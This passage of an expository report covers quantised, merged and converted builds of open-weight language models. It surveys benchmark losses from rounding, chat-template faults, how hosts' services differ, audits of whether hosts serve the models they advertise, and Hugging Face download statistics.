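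**AWQ.** Activation-aware weight quantisation also uses calibration data, but to find the inputs that tend to be largest. It multiplies the weights that handle those inputs by a factor before rounding, and divides the inputs by the same factor. Doubling 0.12 gives 0.24, which rounds to 0.25. With the input halved, the weight acts like 0.125, so its error is 0.005 instead of 0.02. This works as long as the larger weights don't widen the group's step too much.

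GPTQ and AWQ usually need a few hundred passages of text and a graphics card. Quantising takes minutes for small models and hours for very large ones. Frantar and colleagues, who introduced GPTQ in 2022, needed about four hours on one card for a model with 175 billion weights. The process can also fail badly. When Kaya applied GPTQ to the small model Qwen2.5-3B, the build gave each token of the original model's replies, on average, about one eleven-thousandth of its former probability. Using six bits for some layers did not fix the problem.

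**Hardware formats.** Ordinary 4-bit builds expand their weights before multiplying, but some recent chips can multiply 4-bit numbers directly. The formats these chips use have unevenly spaced levels, with more of them near zero, where most weights lie. MXFP4 gives every 32 weights a shared 8-bit scale, which comes to 4.25 bits per weight. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Nvidia's NVFP4, which uses an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights and one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix, or about 4.5 bits per weight. A quantiser can fill either format by simple rounding or with calibration, and needs no special chip to do it. The finished build runs at full speed only on chips that support its format.

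The fastest mode also rounds the activations, which are the numbers that pass from layer to layer. For their largest model, the K2 Team found that rounding both weights and activations to 4 bits lowered the average of three benchmarks by 0.74 points. The loss disappeared with 8-bit or 16-bit activations, so the team concluded that rounding the activations had caused it. But each figure comes from a single run, and the version with 16-bit activations scored 0.75 points above the original. That gain is probably noise, since rounding is unlikely to improve a model, and the loss could be noise too.

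Calibration is harder for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and send each token to only a few. In the largest K2-Horizon model, each token reaches 8 of 192 experts, so a seldom-used expert might receive too little sample text for the software to set its range properly. The team therefore sent every calibration token through every expert. Beam's developers calibrated on long AI-agent tasks because they expect people to use the model that way. A build for Finnish medical notes might work better if calibrated on different text, but anyone who wanted one would have to make it or find someone who had.

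### How much capability a build loses

The K2 Team ran seven benchmarks, covering mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following, on GGUF builds of five models. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Model size | 16-bit | Q8_0 | Q5_K_M | Q4_K_M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 billion (mixture of experts) | 85.3 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| 32 billion | 84.7 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 85.4 |
| 7 billion | 79.4 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 77.3 |
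| 3.7 billion | 73.2 | 71.4 | 71.8 | 66.3 |
| 0.9 billion | 58.8 | 57.9 | 56.7 | 53.5 |

The larger models lost nothing measurable, even at about five bits, while the two smallest lost five to seven points. *Towards Green AI* (2026) also finds that larger models tend to tolerate 4-bit rounding better and suggests that their weights contain more redundancy.

Quantising a model to 8 bits usually has little effect on its performance. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compared an 8-bit build with its original on 32 benchmarks. The build did better on 17 and worse on 15, and the average difference was less than a tenth of a percentage point. The main exception is in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), where the 70-billion-weight Llama-3.1 scored 95.3% at 16 bits and 92.1% at 4 bits, but only 65.1% at 8 bits. Keeping more bits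 should not do more damage, so the likely cause is the particular 8-bit method or its software.

At four bits, the loss of accuracy depends on the format and the task. Kurt tested 13 builds of an 8-billion-weight Llama model on five benchmarks. The original averaged 69.5%, Q4_K_M 69.2% and an older 4-bit type 68.0%. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), an NVFP4 build of an 8-billion-weight Llama lost 3.8 points on school mathematics problems but only 1.3 on a test of general knowledge. An early error has more chances to spoil the answer in a multi-step calculation. Someone who checks a build only on factual questions could miss the larger loss on mathematics.

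Below four bits the losses grow quickly. Kurt's smallest 3-bit build fell from 77.6% to 68.3% on the mathematics problems, although a slightly larger 3-bit type scored 74.1%. *Any-Rate* (2026) tested several methods on a 3-billion-weight model, and at three bits the existing methods averaged about 51% over eight benchmarks. The paper's own method scored 47.5% at two and a half bits and 39.3% at two, where it solved fewer than 4% of the mathematics problems.

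These are mostly short tests, and the K2 Team warns that its results don't establish accuracy at the longest contexts. The average score can also stay the same while individual answers change, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

### Official builds and third-party builds

Some developers quantise their own models. The K2 Team published 23 quantised builds alongside its six models, and the Chinese company Tencent had its own 8-bit build of a translation model on Hugging Face's October trending list. In these cases the same organisation trained the model, chose the rounding and could compare the quantised build with the original.

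A developer can also train the model to tolerate rounding. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains how DeepSeek did this for the experts, which hold most of the weights. The training program keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight, rounds it to 4 bits and computes the model's output from the rounded value. It then corrects the 32-bit copy, where small changes can add up until the weight rounds to a different 4-bit value. In a later stage, when the model learned by trial and error, DeepSeek generated the attempts with real 4-bit weights. The rounding was therefore already part of the model when training ended.

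Third parties make many of the other builds. According to Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news article about Hugging Face's summer report, few of the ten biggest model families have official GGUF versions, and volunteers and companies supply the rest. Developers also make different builds for different chips. *DeepSeek V4 Flash W4A16 FP8* was made for machines that two other builds left out. It lists one by Red Hat for Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips and one by Intel that did not support the popular runtime vLLM.

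When a third party makes the file, there may be no single organisation that takes responsibility for it. The developer tested the model before its weights were rounded, and the third party may have tested the rounded version very little. NVIDIA (2026) describes its build of an updated DeepSeek-V4-Flash as ready for commercial use, but disclaims the underlying model. A business that finds a fault in this build would first have to work out whether the fault came from DeepSeek's training or NVIDIA's rounding, which it can do by running the same prompts through the original weights and the build.

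Documentation varies widely. *Qwen3.8-27B FP8* lists the exact revision of the original model and version of the software, and states that no calibration text was used, so another person could repeat the process and compare the files. *Qwen3.8 27B FP8*, a page with almost the same name, went up before Alibaba had released the model. It contained a recipe from an earlier model and a promise of measurements, but no weights. *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* compares its build with others, but its maker cautions that the builds ran in different software. Some third-party pages only reproduce the developer's benchmark table, which describes the original weights rather than the quantised file.

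Researchers often rely on quantised builds too. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studied hidden reasoning in two very large models using 4-bit builds from other organisations, because the originals would not fit in the available memory. Its findings therefore strictly describe those builds rather than the original models.

### Hard cases

Two 4-bit builds of one model can differ in nearly every weight. In the earlier example, a format that stores a minimum turned 0.12 into 0.10. The older GGUF type Q4_0 stores no minimum and counts its levels from zero. It divides the distance from zero to 0.45 into eight steps of 0.05625, so 0.12 becomes 0.1125. Both files take up about 4.5 bits per weight.

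Two quantised builds of the same model may not perform equally well, even if they are the same size. Kaya made two builds of Qwen2.5-3B in the same 4.5-bit format, one by simple rounding and one with AWQ. Simple rounding made each token of the original model's replies about 13% less probable on average, and AWQ made each about 8% less probable. Builds of the same size can even differ in which requests they refuse. Test results should therefore name the exact file, because "the 4-bit version" could mean any of several builds.

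A model whose only official release is already quantised is harder to classify. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* lists the chat model's precision as a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, and *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) confirms that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 also has 4-bit experts. The V4.1-Flash files take up about 511 GB for some 750 billion weights, or roughly 5.4 bits per weight, which is not much more than in a hobbyist's build. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes two other models released with 4-bit experts, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking.

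When a developer releases a model only with quantised weights, it makes more sense to treat that release as the original, because it isn't a copy of any published model. People should compare other builds against it. A 16-bit file of the model, such as the one in AtomicChat's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 GGUF*, isn't more faithful, because expanding a 4-bit number to 16 bits only stores the same value in more space.

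Anyone who makes a smaller build from this kind of release usually rounds the weights a second time. Debian's manual page for *llama-quantize* warns that this "can severely reduce quality" compared with starting from 16 or 32 bits, and the program only allows it with a special option. If someone has already expanded the file to 16 bits, the program probably can't detect the earlier rounding. ISTA-DASLab had no unrounded version of V4.1-Flash to work from, so its popular build must also have started from weights that DeepSeek had already rounded, though this doesn't make it a bad build.

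### Running a model without a host

At 16 bits, Qwen3.8-27B needs a data-centre card or an expensive Mac, which means many people would have to rent access from a host. A 4-bit build runs on a gaming card, where no host can see how it is used, and it needs no account or internet connection once the user has the files. Hosting services also use quantised builds to save money.

Capable models now fit on personal machines. Qwen reports that Qwen3.8-27B scored 73.0% on a benchmark of command-line tasks, against 78.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic. That score is for the original weights, but the K2 results suggest that a good 4-bit build of a model this size loses little. Interfaze's *Deepseek V4 Gguf*, a copy of the page for Sanfilippo's build, lists an 80.8 GiB file for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights. The file uses about 2.4 bits per weight and is small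 enough for a Mac with 128 GB of memory.

Even when quantised, the very largest models are too large for most people to run on their own hardware. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights, so a build at 2.4 bits per weight would still take up some 840 GB. A user would need several machines working together, or a hosting service.

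## Merges, format conversions, runtimes and hosting services

People who rent access to a model depend on the host's choices, while those who run one at home depend on whoever converted the file and on the program that loads it. The table compares these layers with adapters and quantised builds.

| Layer | Does it change the weights? | Does it change behaviour? | Does it decide who gets access? | Can it see use? |
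|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | It adds a learned change that the user can remove | Yes, on purpose | No | No |
| Quantised build | Yes, by rounding them | Often little at 4 bits, more below that | Indirectly, because it runs on cheaper machines | No |
| Merge | Yes, by combining two or more sets | Yes, sometimes unpredictably | No | No |
| Format conversion | Only if it also changes the precision | Only by mistake, often in the chat template | Indirectly, because it determines which programs can load the model | No |
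| Runtime or desktop application | Usually not, though some round the weights as they load them | Yes, through its settings | Indirectly, through the downloads it recommends | Only if the program sends data back to its maker |
| Hosting service | It can | Yes | Yes, for its own customers | Yes |
| Routing service | No | Yes, by choosing the host | Yes, for its own customers | Yes, for requests that pass through it |

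### Merges

A merge combines the weights of two or more finished models without further training. In the simplest kind, someone takes a matrix *W*₁ from one model and the matrix in the same position, *W*₂, from another, and computes a weighted average:

*W* = *λW*₁ + (1 − *λ*)*W*₂

Here *λ* is the first model's share, between 0 and 1. In an equal merge, weights of 0.12 and 0.20 become 0.16. Repeating this step for every matrix produces a complete new model. Merging this way needs no training data or graphics card. With more than two models, each gets its own share, and the shares add up to 1.

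The matrices must have the same shape, which rules out most pairs of models from different developers. Even when the shapes match, the average can be useless, because the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. For example, two versions of a tiny network might both compute *x* − *y* as a weighted sum of two intermediate numbers. In the first version, the numbers are *x* and *y*, and the weights are 1 and −1. In the second, the numbers are *y* and *x*, and the weights are −1 and 1. Averaging the two versions makes both intermediate numbers (*x* + *y*)/2 and both weights zero, so the merged network always outputs 0.

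Two models trained separately from scratch will almost certainly have their units in different orders. Two fine-tunes of one base start with the same order, and fine-tuning usually moves the weights too little to disturb it. If the base has weights *W*₀ and the fine-tuners added changes Δ₁ and Δ₂, the average is

*W* = *W*₀ + *λ*Δ₁ + (1 − *λ*)Δ₂

The merge keeps the whole base model and a weakened copy of each fine-tune's changes. If someone equally merges a medical fine-tune with one that no longer refuses anything, the result contains half of each set of changes. It won't necessarily refuse half as often as the medical model, because a model's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its weights. The two sets of changes may also interfere with each other, as stacked adapters can. For both reasons, testing the two fine-tunes separately can't establish how the merged model behaves.

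Every weight in this merge depends on both fine-tunes, so the merged model has two parents and doesn't fit in a family tree that allows only one parent per model. Averaging a fine-tune with its own base is a borderline case, because it is a merge by construction but one parent descends from the other. Δ₂ is then zero, and the result is *W*₀ + *λ*Δ₁, the same fine-tune at lower strength.

### Format conversions and chat templates

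A format conversion rewrites a model's files for use in another program, for instance from the developer's format to GGUF. The weights stay the same if the precision does. People often quantise in the same step, which makes the result a quantised build as well.

Besides the weights, the converter has to carry over the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens and numbers them), the settings that describe the model's layers, the tokens that end a reply, and the chat template. A chat model receives one continuous sequence of tokens rather than a list of messages. The template wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking and where the model's reply should begin. The model was trained on those exact markers. If they are wrong, it may still write fluent text, so users can easily mistake the formatting error for a weak model.

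In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer describes testing Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on vLLM with 4,000 requests. Many of them should lead the model to call a tool, which means writing a structured instruction for other software to carry out, such as a search. The model produced 1,286 valid tool calls through Moonshot's own API and 218 on vLLM.

Most of the failures occurred because the prompt lacked the marker that opens the model's turn. The template had an option to add it, but for security reasons vLLM passed on only the options that the template's code named explicitly. Moonshot's code accepted this one through a catch-all, so vLLM dropped it without a warning. The model received a conversation that stopped after the user's message, and it often just continued the text. When the developer built the full prompt outside vLLM and sent it in directly, most of the failures disappeared.

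Two smaller faults remained. vLLM turned empty messages into a list, and the template printed the code for that list into the prompt. vLLM also required each tool call's identifier to begin with "functions." and discarded valid calls whose identifiers didn't. The model tended to leave out this prefix when identifiers in earlier messages used another style. Moonshot's API avoids the problem by renaming old identifiers before the model receives them.

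After Moonshot corrected the template, vLLM reached about 1,000 valid calls with the same weights (the post gives 971 in its text and 1,007 in its table). More than 300 calls still failed, some because the model called tools that weren't in the request. Moonshot's API prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can produce, a feature that vLLM lacked at the time.

Moonshot made its correction in a settings file on Hugging Face, so earlier downloads and GGUF conversions kept the old template.

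### Runtimes and desktop applications

A popular model may have dozens of builds on a hub, and few people compare them. Desktop applications such as LM Studio let users search for and download models. A user who accepts the suggested file runs whichever build the application's makers put first.

Download figures suggest this matters a great deal. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted at most one download per user per day on Hugging Face. The account lmstudio-community, which publishes builds for LM Studio, had 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, followed by DeepSeek with 9.6%. As with the hub's own counts, automated requests may inflate these figures, which also don't show how many people took the recommended file.

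A runtime also needs settings for choosing each token. The model gives every possible token *i* a score *zᵢ*, and the runtime turns the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

*T* is the temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.6 changes them to 97.5% and 2.5%, so lower temperatures make the output more predictable. Another common setting, top-p, drops the least likely tokens before the program picks the next token.

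The right sampling settings differ even between closely related models. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a public test of hosts, ran one version of Kimi K2 at a temperature of 0.6 and the later K2 Thinking at 1.0. A runtime with a single default for all models would get at least one of them wrong. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant portion of users' reports of odd benchmark scores to misuse of such settings. The company responded by fixing the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 on its own API whenever the model reasons before answering, but it can't do the same in software that other people run.

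### Hosting and routing services

Hosts often advertise a model by little more than its name and price. Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that the customer buys a "service object", defined by the model version, the host, the interface, the longest text it accepts, the price, the speed, the reliability and the date. In their data from late 2025, 23 companies offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Listed prices were often close to the developer's, while speed, text limits and error handling varied much more.

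The routing service OpenRouter lists the precision, if any, that each host declares, which may be 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) found that hosts' prices for a single model differed by a factor of up to thirty. Their settings also differed. Of 15 hosted versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned before nearly every answer, three never did, and one did so 38% of the time.

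Hosts can also add their own text before the customer's message, which may show up in the bill because they charge by the token. Parikh found that for 19 of 95 hosted versions, the host billed more input tokens for a message than other hosts of the same model did. For three versions of Llama 3.3 70B, the excess was 25 tokens. Some of these differences may come from chat templates rather than hidden instructions. Hosts can also put a content filter around the model. Solaiman and colleagues warn that an interface can hide such a layer and so distort people's view of how the model performs.

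Unless the customer names a host, a routing service picks one, and it may send the next identical request to another company's machines.

### Testing hosted models against a reference

In the summer of 2024, nine companies were selling access to four of Meta's Llama models through 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one host's version of one model). Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked whether these endpoints produced the same distribution of text as the weights Meta had published. For their main test, they gave both the same 25 prompts and drew an average of ten completions per prompt from each. They scored the similarity of two completions by counting the positions where both had the same character, then computed

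*D* = (average similarity within the host's sample) + (average similarity within the reference sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If both samples come from the same distribution, *D* should be close to zero. The researchers marked an endpoint as failing only if it differed from Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, so ordinary 16-bit serving could pass.

Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model. Only two hosts had disclosed changes that could alter the output. One of them, Together AI, had disclosed quantisation and still passed every test. Gao and colleagues note that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.

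The test could miss altered models. In simulations where the researchers quantised or watermarked the model, it detected a median of 77% of the changes. It did worse when it compared characters instead of tokens, as it had to in the audit of hosts.

The 2024 test can also fail a host that serves the right weights. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran five small models with three different system prompts, without changing the weights. The test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of 15 cases. For three of the five models, a system prompt consisting of a single space was enough to cause the error. They also found that 44% of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter departed from the official chat template, so some of the 11 failures in 2024 may have come from added text rather than altered weights.

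Their own test offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and records which one the model picks. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and raised one false alarm in the 15 system-prompt cases. It accepted seven of nine OpenRouter endpoints, while the 2024 test accepted one. Nobody outside the hosts knows which test was right. A test that ignores small changes to the prompt might also miss small changes to the weights.

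Moonshot's test checks whether hosted models call tools correctly. On 15 November 2025 the company sent 4,000 requests to each host and compared the replies with those from its own API. It measured how often the replies matched on when to call a tool, and what share of the calls had the correct format. The table gives the share of correctly formatted calls for some of the hosts and for two open-source runtimes that Moonshot also tested.

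| Host or runtime | K2-0905, valid calls | K2 Thinking, valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |
| SGLang (runtime) | 73.1% | 95.5% |
| vLLM (runtime) | 76.0% | 87.2% |

AtlasCloud's results nearly match SGLang's for both models. The simplest explanation is that it ran the standard software without Moonshot AI's restriction on tokens, not that it changed the weights. DeepInfra's figures show that a good result for one model doesn't carry over to the next. For each model, two hosts fell below Moonshot's threshold for agreement about when to call a tool. Nebius scored lowest, with 50.6% on a model for which Moonshot considered 80% acceptable. Moonshot competes with these hosts and used its own API as the reference, but it published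 half of the test requests, so others can repeat much of the test.

Its 2026 successor, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, first checks that a host enforces the right settings. It then tests text recognition, other image questions, long mathematical answers, tool calls and coding. Moonshot AI included the long mathematics problems because they expose cache faults and damage from quantisation that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics cards each, which costs far more than the 2024 audits, at a dollar or less each.

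Independent measurements also show large differences in quality between hosts. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, gave 11 hosts of Llama 3.3 70B a short set of multi-step mathematics problems, and scores ranged from 40% to 75%. In larger tests, one host of this model was close to the others on general knowledge but much worse on multi-step reasoning. More expensive hosts were faster, but price had almost no relation to accuracy (a median correlation of 0.05). Hosts that declared the same precision could also differ sharply in accuracy.

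Parikh asked a different question in October 2026: which model is the host running at all? The method relies on one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Parikh put 96 of these to 94 models, up to eight times each, and counted the answers. The score for each candidate model is

Σ log [(*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1*V*)]

where the sum runs over the answers from the unknown model. Here *n* is how often the candidate gave that answer, *N* is how many answers it gave to that question, and *V* is one more than the number of different answers from all the models. The 0.1 keeps a single unfamiliar answer from ruling a candidate out. Forty answers identified the right model 92.5% of the time.

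In an audit of 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, 92 matched the model they were advertised as serving. One of the other four, sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, matched Google's Gemma 4. It twice answered "Gemma 4" when asked its name, and the token counts it billed for three test messages were exactly those expected from Gemma 4. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release but did not address the token counts. By 20 October the endpoint was no longer on OpenRouter. On the day of the audit, OpenRouter had sent it four of ten ordinary requests for Llama 4 Maverick, so customers could have received Gemma without choosing this host.

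A Kimi K2.5 endpoint looked like the older Kimi K2, but other hosts' K2.5 endpoints did too once Parikh turned reasoning off, so a setting probably explains the resemblance. The remaining two cases, one of which involved Mistral's own API, are unresolved.

Gao and colleagues looked for any change in the output, while Parikh looked for the nearest model, so the 92 matches don't mean that hosts have become more faithful since 2024. A quantised Llama would still match Llama in Parikh's test because it is closer to Llama than to any other model. Eighteen of the 92 matching endpoints differed measurably from other hosts of the same model.

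### Is a 4-bit build the same model?

Suppose a host serves a 4-bit build of Llama 3.3 70B and lists it as "Llama 3.3 70B". The listing is false if "the same model" means identical weights, because quantisation changed nearly all of them. It is true if the phrase means any model descended from Meta's, but then a fine-tune with its refusals removed could be listed under the same name.

Behaviour is a better standard, but the answer then depends on the test. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested whether 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Llama 3 could be told apart by their text alone. A simple classifier scored a perfect 1.00 for the 70-billion-weight model but 0.53 for the 8-billion-weight one, where guessing would score 0.5. A customer using the smaller model might never notice if a host served the 4-bit version in place of the 16-bit one.

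Identical weights don't guarantee the same behaviour either, as Kimi K2's 218 tool calls on vLLM showed. Even an honest host can't promise identical answers, because a server's load changes how it groups requests, which affects how it rounds its calculations. Parikh cites an experiment in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 different completions in 1,000 attempts at temperature zero.

It makes more sense to treat "the same model" as a claim that a service behaves like a named reference, within a stated margin, on stated tests. The host in the example could truthfully advertise "a 4-bit build of Llama 3.3 70B", but using the model's name alone would mislead customers into thinking that Meta's test results apply to what they are buying. The official release of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash already stores its experts at 4 bits, so a host that served those files would not be departing from the original.

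Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, describe a hosted model by its family, version, precision, decoding and serving settings, and API behaviour. With the problems that the tests uncovered, an honest label would need at least:

- the exact revision of the original model, and who made the build
- the precision of the weights and of the activations, and the quantisation method
- the default temperature, top-p and reasoning setting, and the longest text the service accepts
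- the version of the chat template, and whether the host adds instructions of its own
- any filters on what goes in or comes out
- the date of the last change, and whether some requests go to a different version

The host should also publish test results for the service as it runs, and short tests aren't enough. Wu and colleagues measured average deviations and rare large ones on seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models. Neither measure was closely related to scores on a science exam, but versions with pronounced rare deviations did worse on long command-line tasks as the model had to do more. With only seven versions, this result is suggestive at best, though the pattern would make sense if some hosts occasionally send requests to a worse copy.

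Customers would still have to trust the label, because a host could recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose checking a small share of requests with verifiable computation, which produces evidence that the host ran the model it promised. They report that this slows the service by less than 1%. However, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* points out that cryptographic checks need the host's cooperation, so a host that mislabels its models can decline to take part.

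## How many derivatives there are, and who makes and downloads them

Parikh could audit 96 hosted endpoints one at a time, but there are far more model files. By the end of November 2026 Hugging Face had more than three million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the hub's autumn report. Nobody knows exactly how many are derivatives, because the hub relies on publishers to name the model they started from, and many don't.

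Alibaba's Qwen is the largest family. Hugging Face published three reports on the hub in 2026, and the table follows Qwen through them.

| Hugging Face's report | Public models | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Spring (March) | More than 2 million | More than 113,000 |
| Summer (August) | 2.96 million | 151,448 |
| Autumn (November) | More than 3 million | More than 170,000 |

The spring figures come from Hugging Face (2026). For the summer report, Constellation Research quotes the passage on derivatives and Wallstreetcn gives the number of models. The counts are fairly consistent. According to the summer report, Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day. Over seven months, the lower rate adds about 38,000, which matches the gap between the first two rows if the spring figure describes the end of 2025. The hub as a whole gained about 2,500 models a day over the same months, so roughly one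 new model in thirteen was a recorded Qwen derivative.

The total depends on the counting rule. In the spring, Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Some of the difference probably comes from models that people built on someone else's copy of Qwen. The summer report named Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google (82,506), apparently ranking publishers by how many models others had built on their files. Qwen had 2.6 times Meta's total, which puts Meta at about 58,000 and Unsloth between that and 82,506. If the ranking does work this way, people have built more models on Unsloth's repackaged files than on Meta's own releases.

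Large companies make derivatives too. Wallstreetcn reports that most of the American open models above 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tunes, quantised builds, conversions or hardware adaptations of Chinese models. The main American originals of that size were Thinking Machines' Inkling, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 series and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large. The chipmaker AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models but no original base model in that range. Both AMD and NVIDIA published more than 200 new model repositories, largely to show what their hardware can do. Many of the derivatives only fit an existing model to a particular chip, so the finding doesn't mean that American laboratories had mostly switched to retraining Chinese models.

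Repository counts are also becoming a worse guide to how many people create repositories. In September 2026, software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on the hub, counting models, datasets and applications together.

### Whose files people download

Longpre and colleagues made the most thorough study of downloads, covering June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine authors worked at Hugging Face, and the team had access to its internal logs.

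The researchers counted each user's downloads of a model at most once a day, and dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads. The second step removed more than half of the hub's 1.88 million models but only 2.4% of the downloads, and left 851,000 models in an analysis spanning 2.2 billion downloads.

For most trends, Longpre and colleagues also ignored downloads of any model more than a year old, because a lot of old software keeps loading old models. For example, the automated tests for vLLM kept fetching OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses. In a revised version of the paper, they tried other age limits. A six-month limit gave the same broad pattern, but sharper, while having no limit left old search and classification models prominent long after they were outdated. The one-year limit is sensible, but it also hides real use, such as the downloads of a hospital that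 might still rely on a three-year-old model.

When someone downloads LM Studio's build of a Qwen model, the download can be credited to lmstudio-community, which published the file, or to Alibaba, which trained the model. The study counts downloads both ways. To credit the base developer, it traces each model to its listed parent, then to that model's parent, until it reaches one with no known parent. If a merge lists several parents, the first gets all the credit, and a repackager that lists no parent keeps the credit itself.

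Download shares can look very different depending on whether they credit the uploader, who chose the precision, format and settings of the file a user received, or the base developer, who trained the model. Longpre and colleagues credited uploaders and found that Chinese organisations had 17.1% of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Hugging Face gives Chinese models 41% of downloads over "the past year", as of March 2026. The periods and filters differ, but crediting probably explains part of the gap, because LM Studio's build of a Qwen model doesn't count as Chinese when the uploader is credited.

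When downloads are credited to whoever uploaded the file, repackagers have a large share. The accounts lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community had 16.4%, 5.4% and 2.6%. These add up to 24.4%, though the paper's text says only "over 22%". DeepSeek and Qwen, the two leading Chinese developers, had a combined 14.2%. Judging by their names, at least four of the ten most downloaded individual files were also conversions, including a version of the video model Wan 2.1 repackaged for the image program ComfyUI and 4-bit builds of small Llama and Qwen models.

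### Adapters for images, quantised builds for size

The researchers took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks to find out how popular models were made. Many models appeared in several weeks, so the sample contained 2,875 distinct models, which accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Trained annotators recorded the methods used to make each model, because the hub's own labels often omit them. An expert checked about a tenth of the annotators' labels and found at least 90% correct in every category.

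The table gives the share of downloads within this sample. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods, such as LoRA, train only a small number of weights.

| Method | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | 0.7% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Merging | 0.0% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

These percentages describe very popular models and don't apply to the hub as a whole. This is why quantised models can have 12.2% in the table even though lmstudio-community alone had 16.4% of downloads in the ranking of accounts. That ranking covered far more models, but only recent ones. Hugging Face attributes the 49.6% to "the top 200 most downloaded models", apparently mistaking the weekly lists of 200 for the whole sample.

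Adapters spread first among people who make images. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, came out in 2022, and image generators' share of the sample's downloads rose from 0.3% in the period up to 2022 to 27.9% in 2023. Parameter-efficient fine-tunes also jumped in 2023. Longpre and colleagues describe thousands of people publishing LoRA adapters and other small files for particular artistic styles. Adapters suit this use because someone might want many styles for one image model and switch between them often. Three of the ten largest accounts in the year to August 2025 (strangerzonehf, alvdansen and Shakker-Labs) are best known for image adapters, and together had 9.0% of downloads.

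The main obstacle with language models is their size, and quantised builds overtook parameter-efficient fine-tunes in 2025. The average downloaded model grew from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025. The median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, so most downloads were still of small models, and a minority of very large ones raised the average. The number of builds for home use has kept growing since the study ended. According to Wallstreetcn, the number of repositories that declare the GGUF format grew by 464% in the first seven months of 2026, while model repositories overall grew by 21.5%.

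Merges, by contrast, fell from 3.8% of downloads in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025. They are easy to make, but evidently few people used them. Some merges may have gone unrecorded, since an annotator working from only a vague description might not have recognised one.

### What download counts miss

Hugging Face's public download counts include a very large number of automated requests. In the first seven months of 2026, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns text into numbers for search software, had 1.55 billion downloads. By comparison, Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads for 851,000 models over five years. Software must have made nearly all of the small model's downloads, and many probably came from machines that had already downloaded the same file.

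Counting each user once a day removes much but not all of this repetition. A server that restarts every night and fetches its model again still adds 365 downloads a year, while a person who downloads one file and uses it every day adds only one.

Download counts also depend on the form of the derivative. An adapter user normally has to download the base model as well, which makes two downloads, while a GGUF user needs only the GGUF build. With one user of each, the base developer gets one download if the study credits uploaders, and three if it credits base developers. Neither method gives the actual number of users, which is two.

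Hugging Face's figures omit copies distributed by other routes, such as downloads from ModelScope or copies that a company shares with a thousand employees over its own network after downloading a model once. The historical data also has gaps, because Longpre and colleagues included only models that were still public when they collected it. A model that its publisher had removed by then is missing from every earlier year too. If publishers are more likely to delete dubious models than others, the data understates how common dubious models were.

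A download doesn't show that anyone ran the model. Likes, the hub's other measure of popularity, are no substitute. In the summer figures, only one model was among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked. The revised study treats downloads as a proxy for "relative attention and reuse", not as a measure of deployment or revenue, which seems about right.

### Why a few accounts supply so many people

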